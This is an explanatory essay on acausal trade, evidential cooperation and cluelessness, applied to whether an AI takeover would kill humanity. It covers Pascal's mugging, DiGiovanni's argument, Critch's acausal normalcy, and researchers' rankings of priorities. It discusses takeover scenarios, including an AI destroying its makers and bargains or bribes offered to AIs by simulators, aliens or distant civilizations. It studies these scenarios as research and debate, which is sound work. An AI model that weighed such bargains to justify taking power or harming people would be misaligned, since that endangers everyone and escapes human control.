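In the puzzle called Pascal's mugging, an unarmed mugger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return tomorrow with a huge reward. Pascal doesn't believe him, but the mugger can keep raising the promised reward until even a tiny chance of getting it is worth more than the wallet. Most people think Pascal should keep his wallet, so they doubt any argument that multiplies a huge payoff by a tiny probability.

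Defenders of evidential cooperation reply that the probabilities they rely on aren't tiny. Several leading cosmological theories imply that the universe is infinite, and a significant minority of academic philosophers support evidential decision theory. But the defenders concede that the objection is valid against someone who is nearly certain of causal decision theory and follows the evidential theory only because its stakes are larger.

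That concession limits the wager. If the player's credence in the evidential theory were one in a billion instead of 1%, about 11 billion weakly linked people would be enough to make up for the lower credence, and Bostrom's estimate implies nearly a million times that number. In an infinite universe, any credence above zero would be enough under the method MacAskill and colleagues use to compare infinite worlds. They acknowledge that this method has serious problems. For example, it can conflict with the principle that one world is better than another if it contains the same people, with some better off and none worse off.

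If any credence above zero were enough, the player would have to follow the evidential theory however absurd they found it. The same reasoning would favour any theory with larger stakes, no matter how strange. The wager is reasonable for someone who gives the evidential theory a credence of 10%, or perhaps even 1%, but at one in a billion it is hard to distinguish from Pascal's mugging.

Having only a small influence on each distant agent is a different matter. Suppose one person's work has a one in a million chance of preventing a takeover, and a billion people in the same position elsewhere make the same choice. If their outcomes are independent, they will almost certainly prevent about 1,000 takeovers. But if one in a million is the chance that their shared method works, it will work for all of them or none, and having a billion people try it doesn't make it more likely to work.

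Many of the tiny numbers in this debate aren't probabilities. One part in 60 billion, for instance, is the share of its resources that an AI would lose by waiting a month. Matolcsi's simulation bargain works only if the AI thinks there is more than about a 9% chance that it is in a simulation. That may be too much to expect, but it isn't a tiny probability like the one in Pascal's mugging. The Pascal's mugging objection fits better when an AI would spare people because of a one in a million chance that doing so prevents a war with aliens. Even then, unlike Pascal, who would lose his wallet, the AI would give up very little.

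### Cluelessness

A huge effect is a reason to act only if someone can tell whether it is good or bad. Philosophers call the inability to tell "cluelessness". DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, summarizes an argument from his series *The challenge of unawareness for impartial altruist action guidance*. It has three premises:

- To prefer one act to another for the good of everyone, a person needs grounds to expect that an idealized version of themselves, who could add up all the consequences, would find that act better.
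- If a person's picture of the consequences is too coarse, they have no grounds to expect this of either act, or to call the acts equally good.
- People's picture of the consequences across the whole universe is that coarse, partly because many possible consequences have never occurred to anyone.

If all three are true, concern for the total good gives nobody a reason to prefer any act to any other, so it gives nobody a reason to try to prevent an AI takeover. DiGiovanni's series describes a person who wants to prevent one and keeps finding ways the attempt could go wrong. It might speed up a race between AI companies or leave power with humans whose values are worse than the AI's. If nothing from Earth expands into space, aliens might use that space better or worse than humans or AI would have. The effects of acausal trade might outweigh all of this, and the person can't tell whether those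 effects would be good or bad.

A participant in a discussion of evidential cooperation gave an example with numbers. Suppose there is a 10% chance that choices have acausal influence. If they do, some act has an expected value anywhere between −5 × 10⁵⁰ and 10⁵¹, and nobody can narrow the range. If they don't, its expected value is 10²⁰. Overall, the expected value lies between

−5 × 10⁴⁹ and 10⁵⁰

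The ordinary benefit of 10²⁰ is far too small to affect either end of the range. This is awkward for the evidentialist's wager, because the large distant stakes that make the evidential theory dominate also make uncertainty about their direction dominate. Someone could use the middle of the range, which is positive, but DiGiovanni would object that nothing justifies choosing that point over a negative one. An extra benefit of 10³⁰ would break an exact tie, but it wouldn't settle the matter here because it would leave the range almost unchanged.

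MacAskill and Soares have each suggested that effects nobody has thought of should cancel out on average, since nobody knows whether they are good or bad. DiGiovanni answers that this ignorance is no reason to assume they balance exactly. Discovering a new effect should also change what people expect of those still undiscovered, which would upset any balance they had assumed. Soares has also argued that any two acts can be compared, because people always have to choose something. The reply is that having to choose doesn't give people an altruistic reason to choose one act over the other.

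Another objection is that the argument would make people clueless about everything. Nobody has thought through every possible consequence of eating a sandwich, but people eat sandwiches without worrying. DiGiovanni answers that people understand sandwiches fairly well and have a long record of eating them safely. One critic replies that unknown dangers are by definition not understood, so nobody can show that sandwiches have fewer of them than the far future does. But people have safely eaten billions of sandwiches, which is evidence against hidden dangers of any kind, and there is no comparable record for settling galaxies.

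In 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum, where much of this debate takes place, held a competition for critiques of cluelessness and received 76 essays. The three judges, including DiGiovanni, awarded the ordinary prizes but withheld the special prize of up to $50,000 because no entry had significantly changed their minds.

Even if the argument succeeds, it applies only to concern for everyone, however distant. People can still have reasons to be honest or compassionate, or to protect their friends. Someone who wants their friends to survive the arrival of superintelligence doesn't have to add up consequences across the universe. DiGiovanni thinks that even protecting friends could be difficult, because events would be so unfamiliar that an attempt to prevent a catastrophe might backfire.

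People who reject the argument have to decide which premise is wrong. Anyone who thinks people should always act on their best guess about the total consequences has to include aliens, simulators and acausal trade in that guess. People who think they may set aside whatever they are clueless about can ignore these things, but they may also have to set aside most of the far future. In that case, DiGiovanni thinks they should arguably favour work with near-term benefits. It would be inconsistent to dismiss acausal trade as too uncertain while confidently predicting the value of a human civilization a billion years from now.

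### Long chains

For a trade between branches to save people, the AI has to reason acausally and care about other branches. Survivors have to be common enough to compensate the AI, willing to do so, and able to predict what it does. The AI also has to have no better offer for a different outcome, and be free to delay its growth without losing to a rival. If each of these seven conditions has an 80% chance of holding, given that the previous ones do, the trade has about a 21% chance of working. If each has a 50% chance, the trade has less than a 1% chance. People whose estimates for each condition seem fairly close can therefore disagree greatly about whether the trade would work.

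Treating the steps as independent can make such a calculation too pessimistic. For example, an AI that reasons acausally may also be more likely to care about distant places. The calculation can also be too optimistic, because it may leave out a step that nobody has thought of.

The view that a takeover would kill everyone also depends on several assumptions, since the AI's own kindness, trade between branches, possible simulators and aliens would all have to fail to save people. If each had an independent 30% chance of saving them, all four would fail only 24% of the time. If they always succeeded or failed together, they would fail 70% of the time. The number of uncertain steps is therefore a reason to distrust precise figures, but not a reason to be confident that everyone would die.

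In estimating deaths from a takeover, Redwood Research also sets aside the possibility that people are already living in a simulation, which it calls a "huge complication" in its notes. The estimates apply to the real world, or to a simulation that continued faithfully.

### Wishful thinking

Soares aimed his 2022 argument at people who hope that an AI will share the universe with them for decision-theoretic reasons. There is an obvious reason to suspect wishful thinking when people hope for a last-minute rescue from a disaster they failed to prevent. Survivors who remember being afraid for their families are easier to imagine than strangers who want humans for a zoo. DiGiovanni notes that people may be especially likely to consider hypotheses they find interesting, and the same may be true of comforting ones. One remedy is to look as hard for hostile or indifferent bidders as for friendly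 ones.

Not everyone who defends these arguments is looking for comfort. Ryan Greenblatt wrote Redwood Research's notes because he disagreed with someone who thought deaths and extinction were much less likely than he did. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who has proved theorems about cooperation between programs, says several people have told him that thinking about acausal trade damaged the mental health of people they know. He blames the way others have presented the subject, with too much attention to the worst possible trades.

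A person's motives also don't settle whether their argument is right. Soares gave up his objection about sampling because he found it was mistaken. Suspected wishful thinking is a good reason to check an argument again, particularly one that depends on a guess about what distant beings want.

### Doubting an argument or doubting its use

An argument can be correct without changing any decision. Greenblatt, for example, finds it implausible that a takeover would almost certainly kill everyone, but doesn't think this should change anyone's actions much.

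On the rough estimates of deaths already given, the bargains might change little. If a takeover would kill about 65% of people without bargains and 50% with them, bargains reduce the number of lives saved by preventing a takeover by about 23%. This would change someone's choice between preventing a takeover and another project only if the other project saved at least 77% as many lives as preventing a takeover would without bargains. Even someone who is sure that the bargains work would seldom face so close a choice.

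Alien settlement could matter more to decisions than acausal bargains. Riché's figures imply that allowing for aliens sharply lowers the priority of preventing extinction from war or disease. A person could therefore have more reason to study the claims about aliens, even if they find them less convincing than the claims about bargains.

How much weight an argument deserves also depends on how soon the decision it affects must be made. Developers have to decide soon whether to train their systems to ignore offers from outsiders, which would block helpful offers as well as bribes. Even a doubtful argument about bargains may be worth some attention for that decision, whereas nobody has to decide now how many galaxies to give to distant AIs.

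### Acausal normalcy

Critch takes a position between dismissing acausal reasoning and planning around particular trades. He thinks distant civilizations could reach agreement by working out which norms most of them would accept, without simulating each other or bargaining in pairs. He calls the result "acausal normalcy" because he expects many of these norms to resemble ordinary human ones.

His mathematical starting point is a result called Payor's lemma. Let *x* be the statement that everyone upholds a certain norm. Suppose it is provable that everyone follows this policy: uphold the norm if one can prove that a proof of *x* would make *x* true. This looks circular, but it works:

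1. If *x* is true, then it is trivially true that a proof of *x* would make *x* true.
2. So anyone who had a proof of *x* could also prove that a proof of *x* would make *x* true.
3. Under the policy, everyone would then uphold the norm. A proof of *x* would therefore make *x* true.
4. The first three steps prove exactly what the policy requires, so everyone upholds the norm.

The reasoning ends after a few lines, whereas two civilizations that tried to simulate each other could keep simulating simulations forever. But the reasoning works only for agents who provably follow such a policy, and the lemma gives an AI no reason to adopt it.

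Critch guesses that many widely shared norms concern respect for boundaries, such as the walls of a home or the border of a country. Under such a norm, for example, aliens should get people's consent before visiting Earth. He also argues that most species that exist want to go on existing, so they are unlikely to agree on rules that forbid it. An AI that destroyed its makers to save a month would presumably violate such norms.

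Critch doesn't expect acausal normalcy to protect anyone from a takeover. He strongly suspects that AIs would not automatically discover and obey its norms, and he says it neither solves AI safety nor makes it less important. One reader added that a being may care less about cooperating the more powerful it is, although even a very powerful one can't be sure that nobody is stronger. The effect of power on cooperation is a serious problem here, since an AI that has just taken over is more powerful than anyone it can see.

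The practical advice is that acausal considerations should push people slightly further towards things most of them already approve of, such as honesty, nonviolence and charity. People who follow this advice therefore lose little if the theory behind it is wrong, but the theory also adds little to what they already believe.

### Leaving the decision for later

Several people who take these arguments seriously advise leaving the details until later. Finnveden points out that future decision-makers will know much more about what other civilizations value, and will be deciding directly what to do with the galaxies. Shlegeris gives similar advice about the simulation bargain. Until then, defenders of evidential cooperation favour acts that a wide range of distant agents would welcome, such as making AIs cooperative whether or not they are aligned.

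Waiting also has drawbacks. If AIs take over first, the people who postponed the question may never get to answer it, and the AIs might not consider cooperation at all. Learning more about distant agents could also make our choices weaker evidence about them, so some defenders think an early commitment to cooperate might be useful. They also accept that work on making AIs cooperate with distant agents could take effort away from aligning the AIs.

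### How researchers rank the subject

At an Existential Security Summit in February 2026, MacAskill asked participants to rank nine areas of work. They were to imagine assigning a highly capable person who could work productively on any of them. Sixteen people answered, and their combined ranking was:

| Rank | Area |
|---|---|
| 1 | Concentration of human power through AI |
| 2 | Misaligned AI that seeks power |
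| 3 (tie) | AI's effects on how people reason, coordinate and make decisions |
| 3 (tie) | Governance after the arrival of human-level AI |
| 5 | Biological risks |
| 6 | The character of AI systems |
| 7 | The wellbeing and rights of AI systems |
| 8 | Acausal trade |
| 9 | Governance of space |

MacAskill warned that the sample was tiny and that the people who chose to answer were probably not typical. Respondents were also judging where to send one more capable person, so a low rank doesn't mean they thought the arguments were false. They may have thought the work could wait, or that one more person would make little progress.

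Some researchers have put rough numbers on the value of evidential cooperation. Christiano guessed that learning everything worth knowing about it, including what it recommends and whether people could put it into practice, would be worth 5% to 10% as much as learning everything worth knowing about aligning AI. He later said that two of the guesses behind this figure, both 20%, seemed too low. Oesterheld gave a higher estimate. He thought acting on the idea was worth roughly as much as multiplying his resources, and those of similar agents who share his values, by 1.5 to 5.
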